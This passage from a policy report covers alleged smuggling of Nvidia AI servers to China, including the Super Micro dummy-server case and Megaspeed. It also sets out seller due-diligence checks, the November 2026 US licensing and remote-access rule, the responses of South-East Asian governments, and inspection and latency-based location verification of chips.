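The payments look stranger in the case of Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Federal agents arrested Lui in California on 1 October 2026, and prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

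Shipping companies normally collect money for moving goods and do not pay for the goods themselves. A bank could have noticed this pattern, and EarthMade certainly could have, but EarthMade's owner is the defendant. The manufacturers whose servers it bought probably could not see it.

### False labels and half-true destinations

The cases against two more defendants in Operation Gatekeeper show what can happen after a sale that looks purely domestic. One defendant, Fanyue Gong, owns a technology company in New York. His alleged co-conspirators obtained Nvidia processors through straw purchasers, who pose as the real customer while buying for someone else. These purchasers said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence.

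Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. The export papers described the contents as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled goods and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. After federal officers detained one shipment, he allegedly discussed what story would get it released.

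By that stage the original sellers no longer knew where the chips were. A sale within the United States is not an export, so a seller who believed what the straw purchasers said had no export licence to apply for. If a seller delivered directly to one of the warehouses, the address was a possible clue. Resellers also use warehouses for honest reasons, but these processors are only useful in a suitable computer, usually in a data centre, so the seller could have asked where they would be installed.

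A declared foreign destination can be just as uninformative. In one alleged transaction, Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers and sent them from California to Kuala Lumpur. According to Kovar, another member of the alleged scheme later admitted to an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received the servers. If so, the shipping papers could have accurately recorded the shipment to Kuala Lumpur without showing that the servers would end up in China.

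Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, with Thailand as the transit country, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

A Taiwanese case suggests that some buyers may divert only part of an order. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 processors had entered China, EconoTimes reports. If the other 56 stayed where the seller expected them, a buyer could have shown a visitor a room full of genuine machines. Choosing servers at random from the sales records would have worked much better. With three random choices, the chance of picking only servers that were still there is:

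(56 ÷ 130) × (55 ÷ 129) × (54 ÷ 128) ≈ 8%

So the visitor would have had about a 92% chance of asking for at least one missing server.

### The dummy servers

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a server maker based in California. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker.

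From about 2024, employees and associates linked to Super Micro allegedly arranged sales of at least $2.5 billion of servers to a South-East Asian company that prosecutors call only "Company-1". *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the route. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for buyers in China.

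The US Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. In the March charges, $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases, but news reports often give it as the amount diverted.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

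Prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses to show the auditors, because the real ones had already gone to China. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. During one inspection, an auditor was allegedly staying elsewhere as the buyer's guest.

A Commerce Department inspector saw the same dummy servers that the company's auditors had seen, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. On 18 December 2025, the day before the visit, a camera recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummy servers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

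On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

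Counting boxes was a weak test of whether Company-1 was using the servers, because it didn't measure electricity use. An H200 server with eight processors can draw about 10 kilowatts. If the 2,107 servers were of that kind, running them all at full load would take roughly 21 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 17,000 American homes use on average. A site like that has large electricity bills and needs a large grid connection with a substation, which is much harder to fake than a lease.

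The total might also have raised questions. At $280,000 to $400,000 a server, $2.5 billion buys about 6,000 to 9,000 servers, so 2,107 would be a quarter to a third of them. That comparison is rough, because Company-1 may have placed some orders after August and the count may have covered only one site. But Super Micro could have made an exact comparison from its own sales records.

### Megaspeed, and why blocking a name was not enough

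Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore. The US Commerce and Justice Departments say that Commerce began investigating it in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed to check what had happened to the goods, and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

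The two departments published this timeline in November 2026 to correct what they called inaccurate public information, and praised their own work. They did not announce the visit's findings.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced a new version of the Super Micro indictment, with the first charges that tie Megaspeed to a diversion scheme. The department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a new defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. Shao allegedly financed purchases of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Prosecutors say he used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

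The server maker Super Micro says it had blocked Megaspeed from its business since February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). If so, it refused this customer about four months before Nvidia did. Prosecutors allege that the orders continued anyway.

According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Sun had told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and said in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July 2025, after Nvidia had also refused to sell to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly encouraged Shao to order another 256 servers.

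A hold on Megaspeed's name would not have caught the Japanese order. Super Micro's screening staff would have needed to connect the two buyers through, for example, the broker, the source of the money or the delivery site. Prosecutors say one of the company's most senior people already knew about the connection and kept it from the screening staff.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says that its business is lawful and that it has procedures for complying with US export controls. Shao, like Chang, is a fugitive.

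### A checklist for sellers

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on signs that a buyer may be diverting AI chips. It advised sellers to take extra care with customers that had bought little or no such hardware before October 2022, addresses they cannot confirm, and data centres that cannot show they have the power, cooling and space to run the servers. The criminal cases support that advice and suggest further checks, mainly on resellers and the seller's own staff.

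1. **Find out when the customer started buying AI chips, and what it did before.** A company that appeared soon after the October 2022 controls may exist to supply China. Many honest AI companies are just as young, so this is only a reason to ask more.
2. **Compare the product with the customer's business.** Janford would have failed this test, but a smuggler can choose a better company name for very little money.
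3. **Get the end customer's name from any reseller, and contact that customer independently.** Raymond and Lui are both accused of being the dishonest link themselves. A seller who relies on contact details from the reseller may reach an accomplice.
4. **Ask who is paying for the order.** Money from China, or from a shipping company that should be charging for its services, suggests that the named buyer is acting for someone else. The seller may have to request bank records, because the final payment can come from an ordinary US account.
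5. **Identify the data centre and check that it can run the servers.** The landlord and the electricity supplier are better sources than a lease that the buyer has sent. If the only address is a warehouse or a freight forwarder, the seller does not yet know the destination.
6. **Screen the people around a customer as well as its name.** After refusing a buyer, the seller should look for the same brokers, owners, addresses and funders in later orders, since the refused buyer may return through another company.
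7. **Keep sales staff from lifting compliance holds.** Someone whose job is to win large orders has an obvious reason to explain away a problem. The compliance team also needs a way to reach independent directors if the person applying pressure sits on the board, as Liaw did.
8. **Choose the auditor, and have the servers run a program.** An auditor whom the buyer or the sales team picks may not look hard, and a dummy cannot compute anything. The auditor should select serial numbers from the seller's own records.
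9. **Add up all past orders before accepting the next one.** Each order may look reasonable while the total is far more than the customer could use. A seller with several regional offices has to combine their records first.

A small reseller could not do all of these checks for every sale, and a buyer ordering two servers for a university laboratory should not have to produce its electricity bills. But a seller with a $7.6 million order can easily afford a few phone calls and a site visit. It makes sense to check the buyer's identity and the destination first, and to do the more expensive checks when the order is large or the first answers are poor.

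Most of the checks on the list work only before shipment, when the seller can still refuse the order. An audit after shipment may reveal a problem in time to stop the next order, but the seller has very little power to recover goods already shipped.

### How much can Nvidia know about resale?

Nvidia sells many of its processors to server makers and distributors, so other companies deal with the final buyer. Nvidia can screen its direct customers, but it may know much less about a reseller's customer in Malaysia, and even less about that customer's customer.

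Nvidia has dismissed claims of smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. This denial has been untenable as a general claim since at least October 2025, when Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia's chips.

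After the March 2026 indictment, Nvidia said that it maintains strict compliance measures and does not support diverted systems, according to the news agency UNB. Refusing support probably makes smuggled servers less reliable and more expensive to run. But it does not stop anyone from buying them, and a buyer who cannot get new chips legally may be willing to get repairs elsewhere.

In early December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and promised to find out what had happened. This claim is narrower and harder to dismiss, because the charges against Shao came days later and rest partly on private messages that Nvidia had no obvious way to read. But Nvidia had known since mid-2025 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, and had stopped selling to it. By early December it was examining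 possible export violations and had delayed its quarterly financial report, The Straits Times reports.

The "no sell" list weakens Nvidia's case a little. Investigators asked for records of indirect sales, so they evidently expected Nvidia to have information about buyers beyond its direct customers. Nvidia was also able to act against a named buyer within weeks of the request. Critics can fairly ask why Nvidia acted only after a government letter, given that Super Micro had reportedly blocked the same company in February. However, nobody has shown publicly that Super Micro told Nvidia about the block, and a chipmaker cannot act on a warning it doesn't receive. Requiring companies to report refused customers to BIS would address this problem more directly than a general demand that Nvidia try harder.

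FDD calls the Super Micro case a clear failure of industry self-policing and wants stronger laws on due diligence. If the allegations are true, self-policing did fail. But Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, stopped shipments and sent auditors, which is roughly what critics want companies to do. The process allegedly failed because two managers could undermine it, so a law that only required more checks might have changed little. Requiring someone outside the sales organisation to approve the release of a hold would address the weakness more directly. Nvidia has announced a new compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board, which at least lets that person raise concerns without going through management.

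The Commerce Department's inspector was also shown dummies, so it is hard to blame the companies alone. It is unclear how long the dummies fooled the government, since prosecutors obtained footage of the stickers being moved and brought charges three months later.

FDD also wants to close what it sees as a loophole that lets Chinese companies operating in the United States buy advanced chips there without a licence, because no export has taken place. Restricting those sales might have made purchases harder for a company like Yuan's, which belongs to a Beijing group. It would probably have done much less to stop Janford, Hao Global or EarthMade. All three were American companies with owners living in the United States, so a rule based on corporate nationality could have allowed their purchases.

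Super Micro's position is more difficult than Nvidia's. Its chief executive wrote in March that the accused had deceived the company, and in December it blamed "three rogue individuals". But under the BIS rules a company can be responsible for what its employees know, and Liaw was a co-founder who sat on the board. The government could bring a civil case even without criminal charges against the company. In April 2026, Super Micro announced an investigation by its independent directors. Whether the government should bring a case depends partly on what they find about who lifted the holds and who else saw the warnings.

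## Licences and laws in the countries chips pass through

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now screens chip buyers in South-East Asia alongside sellers. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for many sales of advanced AI chips to four countries in the region and to Brazil. It has also limited how much computing power a data centre anywhere in the world can rent to Chinese companies. But American agents cannot search a warehouse in Johor on their own authority, so what happens to a smuggler there depends largely on local police and law.

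### Five countries where buyers now need a licence

The new requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil and, as Morrison Foerster notes, to transfers within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This should make some cases easier to prove. When Greg Lui allegedly sent 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur, exports to an ordinary Malaysian buyer needed no licence, so the case against him depends on showing that the servers were meant for China. Today, sending the same servers to Kuala Lumpur without a licence would itself be a violation, and so would reselling them to another Malaysian company without one. The requirement does much less against smugglers who disguise the goods, because people who label Nvidia processors as generic computer parts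 are unlikely to apply for a licence.

The five-country requirement does not cover chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the sales. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for it.

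The exclusion is based on the idea that American ownership makes diversion unlikely, but Janford, Hao Global and EarthMade were all American. A similar company could open a Malaysian branch and have servers delivered there without a licence. The exporter's reports would give BIS a record of the sale, but BIS would have to notice the problem after the servers had arrived. Limiting the exclusion to companies that already operate data centres would close most of this gap, and the large American cloud companies would still qualify.

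### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

A Chinese company that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

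The November rule keeps part of the old position, because it controls the chips and not their rental. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from Macau or D:5 countries more than 12 million TPP. If a centre buys chips for other customers and later takes on Chinese ones, its owner or operator must apply for a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a change of use as a transfer even if nobody moves the machines. BIS says it will review applications case by case.

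How many chips 12 million TPP represents depends heavily on the model:

| Processor | TPP of each | Number that reaches the threshold | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 | 300 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 28 |

The B300's score is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers, about 13,500 trillion operations a second without sparsity. On the 8-bit numbers that developers often use for training, it is only about as fast as a B200. The threshold is therefore stricter for B300s than their usefulness for training justifies.

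A past training run gives a sense of what the threshold still allows. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800. That chip was the version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and it performs this kind of arithmetic as fast as an H200. With 760 H200s, the same run would take:

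2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months

A Chinese company could still do useful work at that scale, but it probably could not train a model that could compete with the best current ones.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how long they keep it. A customer who rents 750 H200s for a year gets about 6.6 million processor-hours and stays below the limit, while one who rents 2,000 for a week exceeds it with only 336,000. This makes some sense, because training a large model requires many chips working together. Running a finished model for users is easier to spread over small installations, so the rule does less to prevent it.

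An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of five unrelated operators, and none of the operators would have an obvious way to find out about the other rentals.

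The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows each user, could greatly help a social media company such as ByteDance. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security, but the same chips can train a language model. An operator might notice the difference without reading the customer's code, because a large training run typically keeps every chip busy for weeks, while demand for recommendations rises and falls with how many people are online. This test is less reliable if the customer says it is training a new recommender.

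The two new licence requirements overlap, and a few examples show how they combine:

| Where the chips go | Who will use them | Licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company's site in Johor | Malaysian customers | Yes |
| US cloud company's site in Johor | Malaysian customers | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| US cloud company's site in Johor | Chinese AI developer renting 1,000 H200s | Yes |
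| German company's site in Frankfurt | Chinese AI developer renting 500 H200s | No |
| German company's site in Frankfurt | Chinese retailer's recommender system on 1,000 H200s | No |

Data centres that were already above the threshold "face future export restrictions" if they continue without a licence after 17 February 2027. They could lose access to new chips, but the wording does not mention a fine. BIS may have been cautious because it had told these companies in advisory opinions that its rules did not cover renting. The threat may do little to deter an operator that has no plans to expand.

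### Why these five, and where smugglers might go next

BIS says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The American prosecutions support this for Malaysia and Thailand, which appear in them as transit countries. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and also had an Indonesian subsidiary. According to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), the rule came days after reports that Megaspeed had allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. The public case for including Brazil is much weaker, because none of the prosecutions described above involves it.

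Taiwan is a conspicuous omission. Super Micro's servers allegedly passed through Taiwan on their way to China, and prosecutors in Keelung say that 74 other servers ended up in China. But Taiwanese companies make so many of the world's AI processors and servers that a licence requirement for Taiwan would delay a large part of the industry. Japan is also absent, although Liaw allegedly used a Japanese company to order servers for Megaspeed. BIS must have considered more than the risk of diversion.

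The Japanese order also suggests that some smuggling will move to other countries. Smugglers can open a front company in Japan or India as easily as in Malaysia, and both countries have enough real data centres for a large order to look normal. In a smaller country, an order for thousands of servers would stand out. Moving also takes time and money, because smugglers need new companies, new shippers and often a new cover story for the seller.

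BIS can respond by requiring licences for more countries, but it may be slow to do so. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the licence requirement for Singapore came about two years later. The AI Diffusion Rule would have avoided this delay by requiring licences almost everywhere, but it would have burdened lawful trade much more. A less burdensome option would be to make exporters report every large shipment of AI chips, whatever the country, but let them ship without waiting for approval. BIS could then see a sudden rise in sales to a new destination within a month or two.

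### What the rule costs lawful buyers

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It has 117 approved projects, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) notes that some are still under construction. An operator waiting for a licence still has to pay for its building, its loans and any electricity it has reserved. Lenders may also hesitate to finance a data centre if they don't know whether its chips will arrive. Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, said it was unclear how the rule would affect individual companies' financing.

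These costs fall mainly on non-American operators, whose customers can instead rent from an American cloud company in the same country. That may be partly intentional, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the United States wants other countries to adopt American technology. But a Malaysian company that has done nothing wrong could reasonably object to losing customers to Google because of what Megaspeed allegedly did.

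Uncertainty about the rule adds to the cost. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance and support for companies in Malaysia. The Malaysian government has asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services to third parties. BIS might struggle to answer, because the officials who normally advise exporters may not know what the drafters intended. Its announcement says, very unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Serene Nah, who runs the American data-centre company Digital Realty in the Asia-Pacific, pointed out that the rule is still interim.

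### How the governments replied

None of the South-East Asian governments openly defied the rule. According to Ang, Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects.

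In Malaysia, Johari told data centres to comply. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept limits on companies from China or elsewhere that want to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. BIS's summary of the November rule does not include this export condition and mainly covers advanced chips entering Malaysia, so Anwar may have been describing a separate trade negotiation.

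Representative Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an "important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The ministry promised "necessary steps" but did not specify them.

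### What local law allows

BIS has also threatened governments that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from their countries, require more licences for chips or downgrade their status in the US export control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily cut them off from US exports. The threat to imports is serious for Malaysia, whose semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, or more than $50 billion, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS does not explain in its summary how it would distinguish a government that tolerates smuggling from one that fails to catch it.

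Local police can act only if someone has broken a local law, and moving American chips to China often doesn't break one. Singapore's export controls follow lists agreed among groups of countries. Its government said in early 2025 that it had no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral restrictions, though it expected companies to respect them.

Singaporean prosecutors have used fraud law instead. In February 2025 they charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. The case involved about $390 million of transactions, and each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro and went on to Malaysia, according to K. Shanmugam, Singapore's law minister at the time.

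Prosecutors can bring a fraud charge without tracing the servers to China. They must prove that the buyer lied, so the seller's questions matter more, and there may be no case if the seller never asked any. A written promise about the end user may not stop a determined smuggler, but it gives the police in Singapore evidence for a fraud case.

Taiwan has gone further in writing its own controls. In June 2025 its trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to a list of companies to which Taiwanese exporters may not send strategic high-tech goods without a permit. Supplying Huawei with these goods without a permit now breaks Taiwanese law and, in many cases, American law. TSMC had stopped knowingly supplying Huawei in 2020, so the listing probably matters more to smaller suppliers of materials, equipment and components. The list also covers only the companies it names, so an unlisted front company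 would raise the same problem as Sophgo did.

In October 2026 the Taiwanese government proposed criminal penalties for exporting without a permit. Prosecutors had already brought charges in the Keelung case, but the new offence would be easier to prove than fraud, because they would mainly need to show what left the country and that no one had approved it.

Governments can also help with American investigations. After a request from the FBI, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary and found unused server racks without the expected processors. This suggests that the subsidiary never installed the chips there, but it does not show where they went.

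Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The trade ministry relied on a general clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 because the chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods. The rule depends on traders declaring their chips, so a smuggler can evade it by declaring something else or nothing at all.

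To catch smugglers, Malaysia needs to know which chips enter the country. Johari told parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and that he had asked the United States for a list, The News International reports. Malaysian customs should have the names of companies that import servers, but customs declarations typically use a broad category that does not distinguish H200 servers from ordinary ones. Two weeks earlier, Johari had said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants, which is a weak defence if the government does not know what the tenants imported.

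Malaysia has acted faster when specific companies have been named. In November the United States added Megaspeed and six affiliated companies to the Entity List, and Malaysia told its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host or do business with them.

The request for a list is reasonable, and the November rule makes it easier to meet. BIS will now receive licence applications for non-American buyers in Malaysia and reports on sales to American buyers there. US law generally keeps licence information confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release it if that is in the national interest. BIS might want to leave out companies under investigation, because a leak could warn them.

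With such a list, Malaysian officials could compare imports with export permits. If a company had imported 500 servers and obtained permits to send 40 abroad, the other 460 should still be in Malaysia, and inspectors could ask to see them.

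## Checking where chips are after delivery

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and are being used as declared. Malaysian inspectors would be making one if they asked a company to show them its 460 remaining servers. BIS has made such visits for decades. Location verification, a newer method, needs no visit. A server at a known location measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message, which puts an upper limit on the distance between them. A defence bill before Congress in December 2026 could lead BIS to require end-use checks or location verification for exported AI chips.

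### Who visits, and with whose permission

BIS makes some checks before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods, and makes others after delivery. BIS officers posted at US embassies do much of this work, with help from embassy trade staff and agents who fly in from the United States. They need the host government's consent and a buyer willing to let them in. Local officers may come too, as they did at Megaspeed. Under a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese governments, China's commerce ministry arranges and attends visits there, which gives a buyer time to prepare.

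BIS has some leverage over a government that refuses checks. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can put a buyer on its Unverified List if a government prevents a check on that buyer for 60 days. Sellers then cannot use licence exceptions for the buyer and must collect extra statements from it. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can start moving the buyer to the Entity List.

### What inspectors count

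*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection of a data centre should go. The company first sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors pick a random sample of chips, compare their serial numbers with those reported to BIS, photograph the equipment and then report any discrepancies.

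This assumes that inspectors know how many chips should be there, and often they don't. Licence applications and export filings show what a company has received over the years, not what it has now. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory, but foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and submit half-yearly reports. Extending these requirements to every large buyer would be a cheap improvement.

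A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. Inspectors can switch a machine on and have it display the number stored in its electronics. A stronger check is to have the processor sign a new message with its built-in secret key, which a replica cannot do. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using stickers for a first screening and signatures for confirmation.

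Even a perfect count shows only what was in the room that day. The owner could send the servers to China a week later, or could have borrowed them from another site for the visit. Inspecting both sites on the same day would expose the borrowing, but only if BIS knows about the second site. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in the 1980s, when it concentrated its inspections on individual facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors also cannot tell who is logged in to a rack of H200s by checking that the chips are genuine and running.

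Video tours cost less than in-person visits. The inspector directs a staff member who carries a camera. Because software can now generate convincing live video of a data centre, the inspector makes unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick chips by serial number and tell their owners to send them to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Owners already replace processors that break, about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, so removing a few more would be a small burden. But the deadline looks too generous, because a flight from Guangzhou to Singapore takes about four hours and a smuggler with good contacts might get a single processor back in time.

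### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification begins when a "landmark" server sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in km = reply time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

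Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on a rented Nvidia B200. The quickest exchange between the machine and one of their measuring points took 0.79 milliseconds:

0.79 × 200 ÷ 2 = 79 km

The machine therefore had to be within 79 km of that point.

Export enforcement often needs much less precision. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there to a server in Singapore would take at least 20 milliseconds. If a chip that should be in Johor replies in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km of the server and cannot be in Hainan or any more distant part of China.

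A second server narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside both circles. Suppose the reply to Singapore takes 2 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 200 km of the city. That circle includes Johor, but also the Indonesian island of Batam. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 3.2 milliseconds, the chip is within 320 km of Kuala Lumpur. Johor Bahru is about 290 km from there and Batam about 340 km, so the chip could be in Johor Bahru but not in Batam.

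Real networks are rarely that quick. Cables take detours, messages wait in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the radius, so delay can make the circle too large but never too small. A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because a chip in Johor behind a congested connection can look as distant as one in Shanghai. The server can reduce this problem by repeating the test and keeping the fastest result.

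*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chips near a restricted country may need unusually accurate location estimates. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China by distance alone.

### What the tests found

In their first test, Alpay and Alpay measured reply times between a rented machine said to be in Sofia and 30 measuring points. The tightest limit these times put on the machine's location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. The test rejected 9 of 11 decoy locations, including Singapore and New York, but not Reykjavik, which is about 3,700 km from Sofia.

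They did much better with more measuring points. For the B200, they used 169 volunteer-run probes around the world. They discarded one that had evidently given a false position, since its reply time was physically impossible. Using the other 168, they placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoys. A similar test placed an older Nvidia V100 only within 270 km, because the nearest usable probe was further away. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the density of servers, and somebody has to verify where those servers are.

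This is good evidence about the network part of the method. It is weaker evidence about whether the method would catch a dishonest owner, because the probes timed the host computer's network connection rather than a signed reply from the processor. Someone could have put an ordinary computer in the claimed data centre and passed the work to a GPU elsewhere.

Alpay and Alpay try to close that gap by fingerprinting the processor from tiny differences in the speed of its memory connections. The fingerprints correctly separated two processors, but these were different models. A full scan in one of their tests took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel through fibre to China and back many times, so although the fingerprint identifies the chip, it doesn't establish that the chip is near the computer that replied.

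*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) combines fingerprinting with a timing check. The maker would record each chip's fingerprint before sale. A server would later send the chip a unique challenge, and the reply would have to match the fingerprint and arrive within the expected time. For this to replace a secret key, the chip would have to produce the fingerprint in milliseconds.

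Avellar and Grunewald say engineers have also built a rough prototype of the signed-reply method on Nvidia's H100, and they think companies could deploy the method in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's feasibility as high but estimates that it would take two to four years, and calls its precision relatively low.

### What the chip needs, and how an owner could cheat

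The method depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracts it from a processor in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Johor can sign the replies and the processor will appear to be in Malaysia. Without the key, the computer in Johor has to forward each number to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, and the delay shows that the processor is farther away.

The chip also needs firmware (built-in control software) that replies to the servers and that the owner cannot replace. An owner who can reinstall an older version with a known flaw may be able to get around the protection. The H100 appears to have a safeguard against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says it is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be necessary. If so, location checks on existing chips would deter casual resellers more than well-funded buyers.

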